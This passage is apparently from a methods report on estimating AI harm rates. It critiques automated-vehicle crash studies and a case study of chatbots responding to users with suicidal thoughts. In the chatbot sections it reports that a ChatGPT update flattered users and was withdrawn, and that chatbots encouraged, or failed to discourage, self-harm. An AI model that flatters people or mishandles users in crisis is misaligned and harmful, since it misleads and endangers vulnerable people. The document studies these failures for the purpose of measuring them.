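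To see what the odds ratio measures, take rain as the condition. The number of reported automated crashes in rain, divided by the number of reported human crashes in rain, is the crash ratio in rain. Like any ratio of report counts, it equals the rate ratio times the ratio of miles driven times the reporting ratio. The crash ratio in dry weather has its own three factors. The odds ratio for rain is the crash ratio in rain divided by the crash ratio in dry weather:

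$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{\text{rate ratio, rain}}{\text{rate ratio, dry}} \times \frac{\text{ratio of miles, rain}}{\text{ratio of miles, dry}} \times \frac{\text{reporting ratio, rain}}{\text{reporting ratio, dry}}$$

If automated vehicles and people split their miles between rain and dry weather in the same proportion, and the reporting ratio doesn't depend on the weather, the last two fractions equal 1. The odds ratio then shows how the relative safety of automated vehicles differs between rain and dry weather, but not whether they are safer than people in either.

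Here are three invented fleets. Human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles in dry weather and 8 in rain.

| | Crashes per million miles, dry | Crashes per million miles, rain | Rate ratio, dry | Rate ratio, rain | Odds ratio for rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet A | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Fleet B | 20 | 80 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Fleet C | 40 | 20 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

Fleet A is safer than human drivers in all weather and fleet B is far more dangerous, but they have the same odds ratio. Fleet C has the lowest odds ratio although it crashes 2.5 times as often as human drivers in rain and ten times as often in dry weather.

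Abdel-Aty and Ding found an odds ratio of 0.335 for rain and attributed it to radar, which works better than human eyes in bad weather. But the odds ratio for dry weather is the inverse, 1/0.335, or about 3. If 0.335 meant that automated vehicles were safer than people in rain, the inverse would mean that they were about three times as dangerous when it isn't raining. The claim that automated vehicles are safer in most situations is based on nine of the study's eleven odds ratios being below 1. That count depends on how the researchers defined the categories. If they had entered "not raining" in the model instead of "raining", only eight would have been below 1.

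The ratio of miles could also explain the result for rain. Companies decide when to test, and may keep vehicles in the garage on wet days. If the share of a fleet's miles driven in rain is a third of the share for human drivers at the same places and hours, the odds ratio will be about 0.33 even if rain doesn't change the fleet's safety relative to human drivers. The researchers matched on place and time of day but not on weather, so the matching doesn't prevent this.

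For injuries, the reporting ratio matters most. Automated vehicles' crash records contain many scrapes that a person would never report to the police, so the study's odds ratio of 0.097 for fatal crashes may make automated vehicles' crashes look less deadly than they are. Suppose one crash in 100 is fatal for both kinds of driver, companies report every crash, and people report every fatal crash and half of the others. The odds that a reported crash is fatal are then 1 to 99 for automated vehicles and 1 to 49.5 for human drivers, which gives an odds ratio of 0.5 even though the two groups' crashes are equally likely to be fatal.

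The same equation applies to chatbots. If systems with a training feature account for a larger share of the incidents in long conversations than in short ones, the feature may do more harm in long conversations. People may also have more long conversations with these systems, or journalists may cover those cases more thoroughly. Even if researchers could rule out the last two explanations, they would not know whether the feature raises the harm rate in short conversations or overall.

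### The figure for dawn and dusk

The study's best-known result is an odds ratio of 5.25 (95% confidence interval 2.55 to 10.79) for crashes at dawn or dusk. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that cameras and other sensors may adapt badly to changing light. However, the percentages of crashes in each condition, listed in their supplement, show an association in the opposite direction. The crude odds ratios below come from these percentages alone, without matching or adjustment.

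| | Automated crashes (548) | Human crashes (35,133) | Crude odds ratio | Published odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 2.55% | 4.89% | 0.51 | 5.25 |
| Turning | 10.77% | 10.49% | 1.03 | 1.99 |
| Rain | 2.92% | 5.19% | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Rear-end collision | 48.18% | 45.33% | 1.12 | 0.46 |
| Entering a traffic lane | 9.03% | 3.03% | 3.2 | 0.27 |
| Running off the road | 1.82% | 1.71% | 1.07 | 0.02 |
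| Fatal | 0.18% | 0.89% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Some disagreement between the raw percentages and the model's results is normal, because the human percentages cover all 35,133 crashes rather than the 2,740 used as controls, and the model adjusts for several variables at once. Adjusting for a confounder can even reverse an association. But the result for dawn and dusk changes by a factor of ten, and the matching makes that harder to explain.

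About 14 of the 548 automated crashes happened at dawn or dusk. If adjustment for other variables made little difference, an odds ratio of 5.25 implies that about 14 of the 2,740 controls (0.5%) did too. But the controls came from the same times of day as the automated crashes. If their light conditions had also been the same, about 70 would have happened at dawn or dusk, and the odds ratio would have been 1.

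Crashes matched by time of day can still differ in light, because 6 p.m. in California is daylight in June and dark in December. The odds ratio for dawn and dusk therefore depends on cases and controls from the same hour but different times of the year. If the automated and human crashes came from different months, or if companies and police officers describe twilight differently, the odds ratio could be far from 1 even if the sensors have no fault. It is also sensitive to small errors, since reclassifying seven of the 14 automated crashes as daylight would roughly halve it.

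The result for fatal crashes suggests a more basic problem. A share of 0.18% is one fatal crash among the 548. An odds ratio that depends on a single event has a 95% confidence interval that extends about sevenfold in each direction, but the published interval runs from 0.057 to 0.164, less than twofold in each direction. It would take about 14 fatal automated crashes to produce an interval that narrow, so the percentages and the model can't both correctly describe the same 548 crashes. Until someone finds the error, 5.25 isn't good evidence that automated vehicles do relatively badly at dawn and dusk, nor is the crude 0.51 that they do well.

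A person may have been driving in some of the "automated" crashes. Abdel-Aty and Ding's wider data include 319 rear-end collisions between an automated vehicle and an ordinary one. According to their percentages, a person was driving the automated vehicle in about 139 of these, or 44%. They say they excluded crashes from the matched study if they could not classify the road, but they don't mention excluding crashes in which a person was driving the automated vehicle.

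### Crash rates with different reporting thresholds

The supplement also contains mileage for California, from which it calculates crash rates. In 2019, automated vehicles had 67 crashes in 2.64 million miles, and people had 187,211 in 351 billion:

$$\frac{67}{2.64} = 25.4 \text{ per million miles}, \qquad \frac{187{,}211}{351{,}151} = 0.53 \text{ per million miles}$$

The supplement prints the human crash rate as 0.05 per million miles, a tenth of the correct figure, and the automated rate as 0.03 per thousand miles. Based on the counts, automated vehicles had 48 times as many crashes per mile as people, but a reader who overlooks the different units would conclude that they crash less often. The automated rate fell to 12.8 per million miles in 2020 but was back at 25.1 in 2022.

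The automated and human counts include different crashes, which is a larger obstacle to comparing them than unequal mileage. The human count comes from the state's annual report on fatal and injury crashes, so it omits every crash that damaged only property. In the sample of 548 automated crashes, 66% injured nobody. Abdel-Aty and Ding say that a direct comparison isn't viable because the mileage and number of vehicles are so unequal, but a rate already divides by mileage, and Teoh and colleagues compared 50 million Waymo miles with 222 billion human ones.

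The following table applies one correction after another to the 2019 rates. It assumes that 34% of the automated crashes that year caused an injury, as in the sample of 548. It also uses IIHS's estimate that a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police.

| | Automated, per million miles | Human, per million miles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As counted | 25.4 | 0.53 | 48 |
| Only automated crashes with an injury | 8.7 | 0.53 | 16 |
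| Adding unreported human injury crashes | 8.7 | 0.80 | 11 |
| Counting vehicles that crash instead of crashes | 8.7 | 1.6 | 5.5 |

The two corrections for reporting reduce the ratio from 48 to 11. The last step corrects for a difference in counting. When two ordinary cars collide, the state records one crash but includes the miles of both cars, whereas the automated count includes each automated vehicle in a crash separately. The table uses an assumed two vehicles per crash, which is probably slightly too many.

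Location probably explains much of the remaining ratio of 5.5. The human rate covers every road in California, including freeways and country roads, while companies have done much of their testing on city streets. Teoh and colleagues found 4.06 police-reported human crashes per million miles in the cities where Waymo drove, excluding freeways. They also judged that people would have reported only 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes. If the same proportion held for the automated vehicles in California in 2019, their rate of such crashes would be 4.4 per million miles, or 1.1 times the human figure. That proportion may not hold for other companies' test vehicles, but reporting and location could plausibly explain nearly all of a 48-fold difference. The original ratio is therefore useless as a measure of safety.

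### Comparing the mix of crash types

Jang also compares automated crashes with human crashes, testing whether some types make up a larger share of the automated ones. Jang does not present the result as a crash rate. The comparison needs no mileage, so it can include every company that files reports. The human crashes come from the Crash Report Sampling System, a national sample of police-reported crashes.

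The federal files contained 3,773 reports of crashes involving automated driving. About 800 were older versions of a report or additional reports of the same crash. Jang removed these, along with crashes in parking lots or with the automated system switched off, which left 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026. The comparison used 828 of them because the human data end in 2024.

Jang then used two definitions to decide which of the 828 crashes a human driver would have reported to the police. One includes a crash if it caused at least a minor visible injury, a tow or an inflated airbag. The other includes a crash if a language model, given the company's description, classified it as one a reasonable person would have reported. Jang accepts a difference between automated and human crashes only if it appears under both definitions. This is a sensible way to deal with an unknown reporting threshold,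 though both definitions could be wrong in the same direction.

Two differences passed this test. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically by turning left in front of oncoming traffic, made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. Single-vehicle crashes were also a smaller share, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. The ranges cover the different definitions of a reportable crash and a version of the analysis that weights the human sample to resemble automated vehicles' driving conditions.

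A low share of turn-across-path crashes can't show that automated vehicles have fewer of them per mile. If automated-vehicle and human crashes are reported equally, the rate ratio for one type of crash is its share ratio multiplied by the rate ratio for all crashes. Teoh and colleagues found an overall rate ratio of 0.32 for Waymo. At that ratio, a share ratio of 0.23 to 0.46 implies 0.07 to 0.15 times the human rate of turn-across-path crashes. For a fleet that crashed five times as often as people overall, the same share ratios would imply 1.2 to 2.3 times the human rate. The Waymo figure is more relevant here because most of the driverless crashes in Jang's data are Waymo's.

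Jang's finding for turns isn't directly comparable with Abdel-Aty and Ding's odds ratio of 1.99 for turning, which seems to contradict it. Abdel-Aty and Ding counted vehicles making any kind of turn, while Jang counted one type of collision, in which either vehicle could have been turning. Abdel-Aty and Ding's sample also included vehicles with a safety driver, and their own percentages show almost no difference for turning.

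Both of Jang's findings depend on how well the language model classified the crashes. It matched the files' coded crash type 74% of the time. It found all 59 single-vehicle crashes that the coded fields could identify and added some false ones, so its errors made the difference look smaller than it was. For turns across another vehicle's path, the files have no coded field to check the model against. The model would have had to miss more than half of these crashes to explain the low share. Jang also counted every crash in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn, which gives an upper limit without using the model. The ratio was still below 1 against the ordinary human sample but rose to 1.24 against the weighted one. The finding on turns is therefore less secure than the one on single-vehicle crashes.

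Another weakness is that the companies' descriptions omit facts. In 46% of the crashes where the coded fields named a police agency, the model judged the crash unreportable from a description that never mentioned the police. The descriptions also seem to favor the company's vehicle. In 26 crashes the damage showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the model concluded this from the description in only seven. Researchers who use language models to classify AI incidents from developers' accounts should expect similar errors and check the results against evidence that the developer did not write.

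### Misleading fields in the reports

Companies label driverless vehicles differently in the federal files. When nobody is at the wheel, Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver, while Cruise, a former competitor, entered "remote". A search for only "none" in the comparison period finds 456 crashes, of which 455 are Waymo's. Adding "remote" raises the total to 576 and lowers Waymo's share to 79%. An AI researcher could make the same mistake by selecting systems based on the terms developers use to describe their training. If only one developer uses a particular term, the study will compare that developer with everyone else.

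Tow-aways are an equally unreliable sign of a serious crash. In the full set of incidents, a tow truck removed only the automated vehicle in 791 crashes and removed the other vehicle in 159. The other driver usually hit the automated vehicle, often while it was standing still, so damage alone would not produce such a large difference. Companies have a vehicle towed whenever it can't continue driving itself, for example because a sensor has moved.

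This practice can create a false finding. When Jang counted every tow as a sign of severity, the share of crashes that happened while reversing was 10.3 times the human share, and the share that were sideswipes between vehicles going the same way was 2.2 times the human share. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained and the ratio for sideswipes fell to 0.34. The 2025 amendment kept tow-aways among the serious crashes that companies must report within five days, so researchers who treat those reports as a list of severe crashes will repeat the error.

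Empty vehicles distort comparisons of injuries, as Teoh and colleagues also found. In the crashes Jang compared, someone was injured in 28% of the automated ones and 66% of the human ones. Among automated crashes with someone in the automated vehicle, the figure was 44%. Counting only those automated crashes shrinks the difference from 37.5 to 21.8 percentage points, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the original difference. This comparison is still imperfect because a taxi carrying a passenger may take different routes from one driving to its next customer.

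### Struck vehicles as a measure of traffic

A method called quasi-induced exposure estimates the amount of driving from the crashes themselves. It assumes that drivers who run into another vehicle hit whichever one is in front of them, so the struck vehicles are roughly a random sample of traffic. In case-control terms, the striking vehicles are the cases and the struck vehicles are the controls.

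Suppose automated vehicles drive *M* miles. They run into the vehicle ahead *a* times per mile, and a human-driven vehicle does so *h* times per mile. If nearly all other traffic has a human driver, and an automated vehicle is as easy to hit as any other, other drivers will run into automated vehicles about *h* times per mile too. Then

$$\frac{\text{automated vehicles striking}}{\text{automated vehicles struck}} = \frac{M \times a}{M \times h} = \frac{a}{h}$$

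The unknown mileage cancels, leaving a rate ratio for running into the vehicle ahead. When two human drivers collide this way, one strikes and the other is struck, so the ratio for human drivers is 1.

In rear-end collisions that met the severity criteria, Jang found that automated vehicles hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit, a ratio of 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). Excluding Waymo, the ratio was similar, at 0.143, but the interval was wider, from 0 to 0.45.

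The method fails if automated vehicles are easier to hit than others, for instance because they brake abruptly. If other drivers hit them *k* times as often per mile as they hit ordinary cars, the true rate ratio is 0.121 × *k*. If *k* were 8.3, the ratio would be about 1, and automated vehicles would be no better than people at avoiding such collisions. Abdel-Aty and Ding cite an early study by Favarò and colleagues, in which other drivers hit California test vehicles from behind at about twice the usual rate. If *k* is 2, the rate ratio is 0.24, which is still a large advantage for automated vehicles.

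Jang looked for signs of this bias by checking how often the vehicles were stationary at impact. In rear-end collisions, 52% of the automated vehicles were stationary, compared with 65% of the human-driven ones, so automated vehicles don't seem to get hit because they stop more. This is only weak evidence, because a vehicle that brakes too hard may still be moving when the driver behind hits it.

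Abdel-Aty and Ding's data allow a further check, because people sometimes drove the same test vehicles. Their counts and percentages imply the following numbers of rear-end collisions with ordinary vehicles:

| | Test vehicle hit the other | Other vehicle hit the test vehicle | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated system driving | 19 | 161 | 0.12 |
| Person driving | 48 | 91 | 0.53 |

The ratio of 0.12 for automated driving agrees with Jang's, although both studies use NHTSA's reports and so may share some crashes. The ratio of 0.53 for human drivers is more informative because it suggests a correction. If these drivers were no more careful than average, a ratio of 0.53 instead of 1 implies that other drivers hit the test vehicles about 1.9 times as often as ordinary cars. Applying the same factor to automated driving raises its ratio from 0.12 to about 0.22. The correction should be smaller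 if the test drivers were unusually careful, and larger if other drivers hit the vehicles more often when the automated system is driving because of how it brakes.

Unequal reporting can also bias the method. Since June 2025, companies have not had to report a minor crash in which another driver hits their vehicle, but they still have to report one in which their vehicle hits another. In the earlier example with 100 minor crashes, if 40 of the 80 crashes in which the company's vehicle was struck went unreported, the ratio of striking to struck would rise from 0.25 (20/80) to 0.5 (20/40) without any change in driving. Jang's comparison avoids this problem because it ends in 2024 and includes only the more severe crashes.

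Quasi-induced exposure also measures only one type of crash. A vehicle that never runs into the car ahead could still hit pedestrians or cause other vehicles to swerve, so the ratio of 0.121 can't be applied to all crashes.

For AI agents, the equivalent of a struck vehicle would be an agent interrupted by something outside its control. A cloud service failure, for example, stops every agent that depends on the service, however the agent was trained. If the service's operator has a list of the interrupted sessions, the share with the training feature estimates the feature's share of use at that moment. Investigators could combine several outages to cover different hours and seasons. The estimate would be wrong if agents with the feature used that service more than other agents did. It would also be wrong if their sessions ran longer, since a long session is more likely to be under way when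 a failure occurs. In that case, investigators would be measuring the feature's share of running time, and would need to count harms per hour of use instead of per session.

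## Chatbots and self-harm, with usage estimated from public figures

The crash studies in the previous section tried to work without mileage data. In a case study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues instead used public figures to estimate how much people used chatbots. They concluded that chatbots gave more bad responses to people with suicidal thoughts in 2025 than in 2024, but that the share of such conversations with a bad response fell by almost half. They compared two years rather than systems with and without a training feature, but a study of a feature could estimate use in the same way.

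The method starts with a question in four parts. The subject is conversations between US users and chatbots. The opportunity for harm arises when the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harmful event is that the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them. The period is a calendar year. A conversation about cooking doesn't count as use, and a bad response counts as a harm even if the user isn't hurt.

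### What the databases contained

Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the AIID for matching incidents. It found 2 in 2024 and 12 in 2025. It also estimated how many harms each incident represented, and the yearly total rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase comes from two composite records, which each describe a pattern rather than a single event.

The first is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 975*, which concerns at least 10,000 chatbots that people allegedly created to promote eating disorders, self-harm or the sexualization of minors. This figure can't be used as a count of conversations, because some of the chatbots may never have discussed self-harm with anyone and others may have done so thousands of times. The second, *Incident 1253* from the same database, reports OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users a week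 show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence. The estimate includes these users however ChatGPT replied to them, so those with suicidal thoughts belong in the amount of use rather than the number of harms.

A third composite record, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 951*, adds little to the total but can lead a researcher to count the same person twice. It covers a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots posing as therapists, and it draws on the cases of two teenagers who are already recorded in separate incidents.

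Of the other nine incidents from 2025, three were safety tests and six concerned individual people. The OECD's monitor had 8 matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025, but after the researchers removed composites and duplicates, only one individual case remained from 2024 and three from 2025.

Individual cases in the AIID rose from 2 to 6. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that relevant conversations also tripled, so the number of recorded cases per conversation stayed the same. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the rate ratio runs from 0.2 to 5. We can't tell from these incidents whether chatbots became safer, even if journalists were equally likely to report a case in both years.

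### From weekly users to bad responses

ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. Mengesha and colleagues assumed steady growth between these dates and took 18% of users to be in the US. To include other chatbots, they divided by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots, which fell from about 75% to 60%. For January 2024, this gives

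$$\frac{140 \text{ million} \times 0.18}{0.75} \approx 34 \text{ million US users a week}$$

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, 34 million users would have about 50,000 such conversations a week.

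Finally, Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's tests of its models to estimate the share of these conversations with a bad response. They used 60% until July 2025, while GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, 20% after GPT-5 replaced it in August, and 8% after OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October. The following table repeats the calculation, assuming that ChatGPT's traffic share stayed at 75% in 2024 and fell steadily to 60% during 2025.

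| Period | Average weekly US users, all chatbots | Relevant conversations | Share with a bad response | Conversations with a bad response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 51 million | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January to July 2025 | 115 million | 5.2 million | 60% | 3.1 million |
| August and September 2025 | 188 million | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October to December 2025 | 235 million | 4.6 million | 8% | 0.4 million |
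| All of 2025 | 157 million | 12 million | 33% | 4.0 million |

These totals match the published ones. The harm rate fell from 0.60 (2.4/4) to 0.33 (4/12), a rate ratio of about 0.55, while the number of conversations with a bad response rose by a factor of 1.7.

Most of the usage figures cancel out of the rate. If the true prevalence were 0.30% instead of 0.15%, the bad responses and the relevant conversations would both double, and the rate would still be 0.33. The growth in use matters only because it meant that more of the year's conversations took place after the improvements. If the number of conversations had been the same every month, the 2025 rate would have been 0.40.

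The totals are much less reliable than the rate in this respect. Mengesha and colleagues estimate 243 million weekly US users by December 2025. That is implausibly high, since in another case study they cite 249 million as the number of US adults who use the internet. Dividing by ChatGPT's traffic share probably counts many people twice, because someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini appears as a user of each. The 0.15% figure, by contrast, undercounts conversations, because a person who has five such conversations in a week is counted only once.

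OpenAI also measured the 0.15% for one product in one period, while the case study applies it to every chatbot for 24 months. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the figure a lot when such conversations are this rare. For example, if its software wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 users who had no such conversation, those false alarms would account for 0.10 of the 0.15 percentage points.

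### How certain the trend is

Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimated an uncertainty factor for each total. The factor is 2 for the bad responses, meaning a 95% probability that the true number lies between half and twice the estimate, and 1.5 for the relevant conversations. They then drew random values from these ranges and checked how often each trend appeared.

The resulting weights are 58.6% for "Mitigating" (more use but a lower harm rate), 9.8% for "Escalating" (a higher harm rate without a fall in use) and 31.6% for "Unclassifiable". The last weight is large mainly because their method moves weight to "Unclassifiable" when the draws disagree about a trend's direction. Without that step, the same inputs give about 82% to a falling harm rate and 14% to a rising one, and the 95% range for the rate ratio is 0.18 to 1.7.

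These weights depend on drawing the harms and the amount of use independently. But the researchers calculated the harms from the amount of use, so an error in the number of users would affect both and leave the rate unchanged. Some draws contain more conversations with a bad response than relevant conversations, since twice 2.4 million is more than 4 million. A better calculation would vary the share of bad responses directly, because the fall in the rate depends on it.

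The incident records have almost no influence on the weights. The method uses the number of recorded harms as a minimum, on the reasoning that the true number can't be lower, and a minimum of 10,014 makes no difference to an estimate of 4 million.

### OpenAI's grading of its own models

The whole fall in the rate comes from OpenAI's assessment of its own models. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, and says the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, so the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably much too high. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the test conversations in both years, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, and the rate ratio would still be 0.55. The ratio would change only if ordinary conversations improved by a different proportion than the test conversations.

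OpenAI also reports that, in actual use, its model gives 65% fewer responses that fall short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm. This supports the claim of an improvement, but OpenAI also uses the guidelines that define a good response to help train the model, and a model can get better at following them without making users any safer. OpenAI's standards may also be stricter than the case study's test, which is whether the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

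The size of the improvement depends on the test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published 16 days apart, both score the August and October versions of GPT-5. The table shows the failure rates from both addenda and from the test of over 1,000 conversations in OpenAI's October article.

| Test | Failures, August GPT-5 | Failures, October GPT-5 | Reduction |
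|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm conversations, October article | 23% | 9% | 61% |
| Self-harm intent, October addendum | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |
| Self-harm intent, November addendum | 10.7% | 10.7% | None |
| Self-harm instructions, October addendum | 19.5% | 11.0% | 44% |
| Self-harm instructions, November addendum | 14.2% | 5.7% | 60% |

The two addenda use the same category names and compare the same two versions, yet one shows failures on self-harm intent falling by almost half and the other shows no change. OpenAI had warned that its tests might change and that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones.

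Mental health clinicians also found a smaller improvement than the case study assumes. In OpenAI's October article, they judged that the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. If GPT-4o's failure rate was 60%, the updated GPT-5's would be 29%, not 8%. The clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of responses, so their estimate is uncertain too.

The 60% figure is least reliable for early 2024, because OpenAI published no comparable data for the models before GPT-4o. Using one figure until July 2025 also hides changes within that period, such as the unusually flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025.

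### If other chatbots did not improve

Mengesha and colleagues assumed that every chatbot improved when ChatGPT did. By December 2025, about 40% of use was on other chatbots. The next table gives the 2025 rate if those chatbots stayed at 60%, or if ChatGPT improved only as much as the clinicians' ratings imply.

| Assumption from August 2025 onwards | Conversations with a bad response, 2025 | Rate, 2025 | Rate ratio, 2025 to 2024 |
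|---|---|---|---|
| All chatbots fall to 20%, then 8% (as published) | 4.0 million | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| ChatGPT falls to 20%, then 8%; others stay at 60% | 5.3 million | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| All chatbots fall to 29% | 5.2 million | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| ChatGPT falls to 29%; others stay at 60% | 6.0 million | 0.49 | 0.81 |

The rate falls in every row, but by only 19% in the last one. The other chatbots' failure rate may not have been 60% to begin with. If we keep the published figures for ChatGPT and assume any constant failure rate from 0% to 100% for the other chatbots, the rate ratio lies between 0.50 and 0.81. The fall would disappear only if the other chatbots had become much worse, for example if their failure rate had risen from 20% in 2024 to 80% in 2025.

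Some independent evidence suggests that other chatbots improved too. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published tests of 77 model variants from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Across more than 50,000 simulated conversations, newer models responded significantly better to users in obvious crisis but sometimes still struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. The variants date from May 2024 to July 2026, so some of the improvement may have come after the period in the case study.

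Companion chatbots may be an exception. Mengesha and colleagues note that Character.AI, the largest platform for talking to invented characters, had 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025. Such platforms are popular with teenagers, and their designers made the characters agreeable. Many of the best-known suicide cases involve teenagers, so a rate based mostly on adult ChatGPT users could fall while the rate among teenagers rose.

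### Bad responses and injuries

A training feature may not affect bad responses and injuries equally. Suppose a million people with suicidal thoughts each have one conversation with an old model, and 60% get a bad response. Of the people who get a bad response, 10 in a million later injure themselves, compared with 5 in a million of those who get a good one. That makes 6 + 2 = 8 injuries. If a new model halves the share of bad responses to 30%, there are 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 injuries. Bad responses fall by 50% but injuries by only 19%, because many of these people were at risk whatever the chatbot replied.

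If the new model removed only the mildest failures, the remaining failures would be more dangerous on average. At 20 injuries per million bad responses, there would be 6 + 3.5 = 9.5 injuries, more than with the old model.

A user can also be harmed without any response that a grader would mark as bad. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* makes this point in discussing a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. A study that grades individual responses would miss such harm, so graders need to read entire conversations, and sometimes several by the same user.

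Studies of injuries have the opposite problem, because other people may not know that the injured person used a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, best friend and therapist didn't know how ill she was. Months later, her friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on her laptop. A study limited to deaths that the police or family had already linked to a chatbot would have missed hers until then. Finding the conversations doesn't establish whether ChatGPT made her death more or less likely.

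For a first study of a training feature, bad responses are a more practical outcome to measure than injuries. If a third of relevant conversations contain a bad response, researchers can estimate that share to within about 4 percentage points by grading 500 conversations per model. A sample of similar size would contain too few injuries to estimate their rate. Researchers should also count bad responses per user, in case the feature leads people to hold more of these conversations.

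### Rates by model version and user group

Even a perfect measurement of a fall in the harm rate between 2024 and 2025 would not show what caused it, because OpenAI changed more than ChatGPT's training. When it retrained the default model, it also routed sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks.

To study a training feature, researchers would need the rate of bad responses for each model version, with each response counted under the model that produced it after any rerouting. They would also need the rate for each group of users, such as teenagers and adults, because age would confound the comparison if the mix of users changed between versions.

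The versions would also have to be measured in the same way. The same clinicians could use one definition to grade real conversations with each version from the same weeks, without knowing which version wrote the answers.

OpenAI already does something close to this in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. According to its GPT-5.1 addendum, early measurements for self-harm and suicide showed no difference between GPT-5.1 Instant and the October GPT-5, but with low statistical confidence because these conversations are rare. If a million people use each version for a week, about 1,500 in each group will have a relevant conversation. If one version responds badly in 5% of cases and the other in 4%, the test would find 75 and 60 bad responses, a ratio of 0.80 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.57 to 1.12. Ten million users per version would narrow the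 interval to between 0.72 and 0.89.

Newer public figures don't yet provide such a comparison. NPR was still using the 0.15% estimate in August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than one billion. If the percentage has not changed, at least 1.5 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% in tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant. We can't convert these figures into a harm rate without the starting rate of safe responses. A 50% improvement could mean going from 60% safe to 90%, which cuts unsafe responses by three quarters, or from 40% to 60%, which cuts them by a third.

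Other figures include absolute rates. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's finding that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Failures would then have fallen from 14% to about 1%, a ratio of about 0.07. However, simulated users may behave differently from real ones, and this is again OpenAI's own assessment.

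MentalHealthBench, an open set of tests that OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed experts, could help with consistent measurement because other companies can use it too. But it doesn't measure harm rates in actual use.

Data by age are also incomplete. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT for Teens often alerted parents late or not at all when test accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI objected that parental controls might not yet have been active on many of the accounts. OpenAI's figure is for time spent, and Common Sense Media's failures come from just over a dozen test accounts, so dividing the failures by the time spent would not give a harm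 rate for teenagers.

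## Changes with a known date: ChatGPT in April 2025 and Tesla's removal of radar

When a developer changes a product on a known date, investigators can compare the harms shortly before and after the change. Most of the users and the product stay the same over a few weeks, so this comparison has fewer confounders than one between two products or two calendar years. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that it had trained partly on users' ratings, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. In 2021 Tesla stopped fitting radar to some of its cars, and owners later complained that the cars braked for no reason. Only the ChatGPT case involves a training feature, but the removal of radar, a deployment feature, left a much longer record of complaints.

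### Allowing for a trend

The Autosteer studies compared one period before installation with one period after it. An interrupted time series uses many measurements on each side of the date, such as weekly counts, to separate the effect of the change from a trend that was already under way. Suppose reports of harm rise by one each week, from 10 to 21 over the 12 weeks before an update and from 22 to 33 over the 12 weeks after it. The weekly average rises from 15.5 to 27.5, or by 77%, although the update made no difference. The usual model is

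$$\text{expected reports in week } t = a + bt + cD_t + d(t - T)D_t$$

where *T* is the week of the change and *D* is 0 before it and 1 from then on. The starting level is *a*, the earlier weekly trend is *b*, the immediate jump is *c*, and the later change in the trend is *d*. In the example *b* is 1, and *c* and *d* are both 0. A harm that takes months to develop would affect *d* more than *c*. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) fits a model of this kind to weekly activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, before and after the launch of ChatGPT.

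The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else relevant changed at the same time. The number of reports depends on the amount of use, the harm rate and the reporting probability, so a jump in any of the three will appear as *c*.

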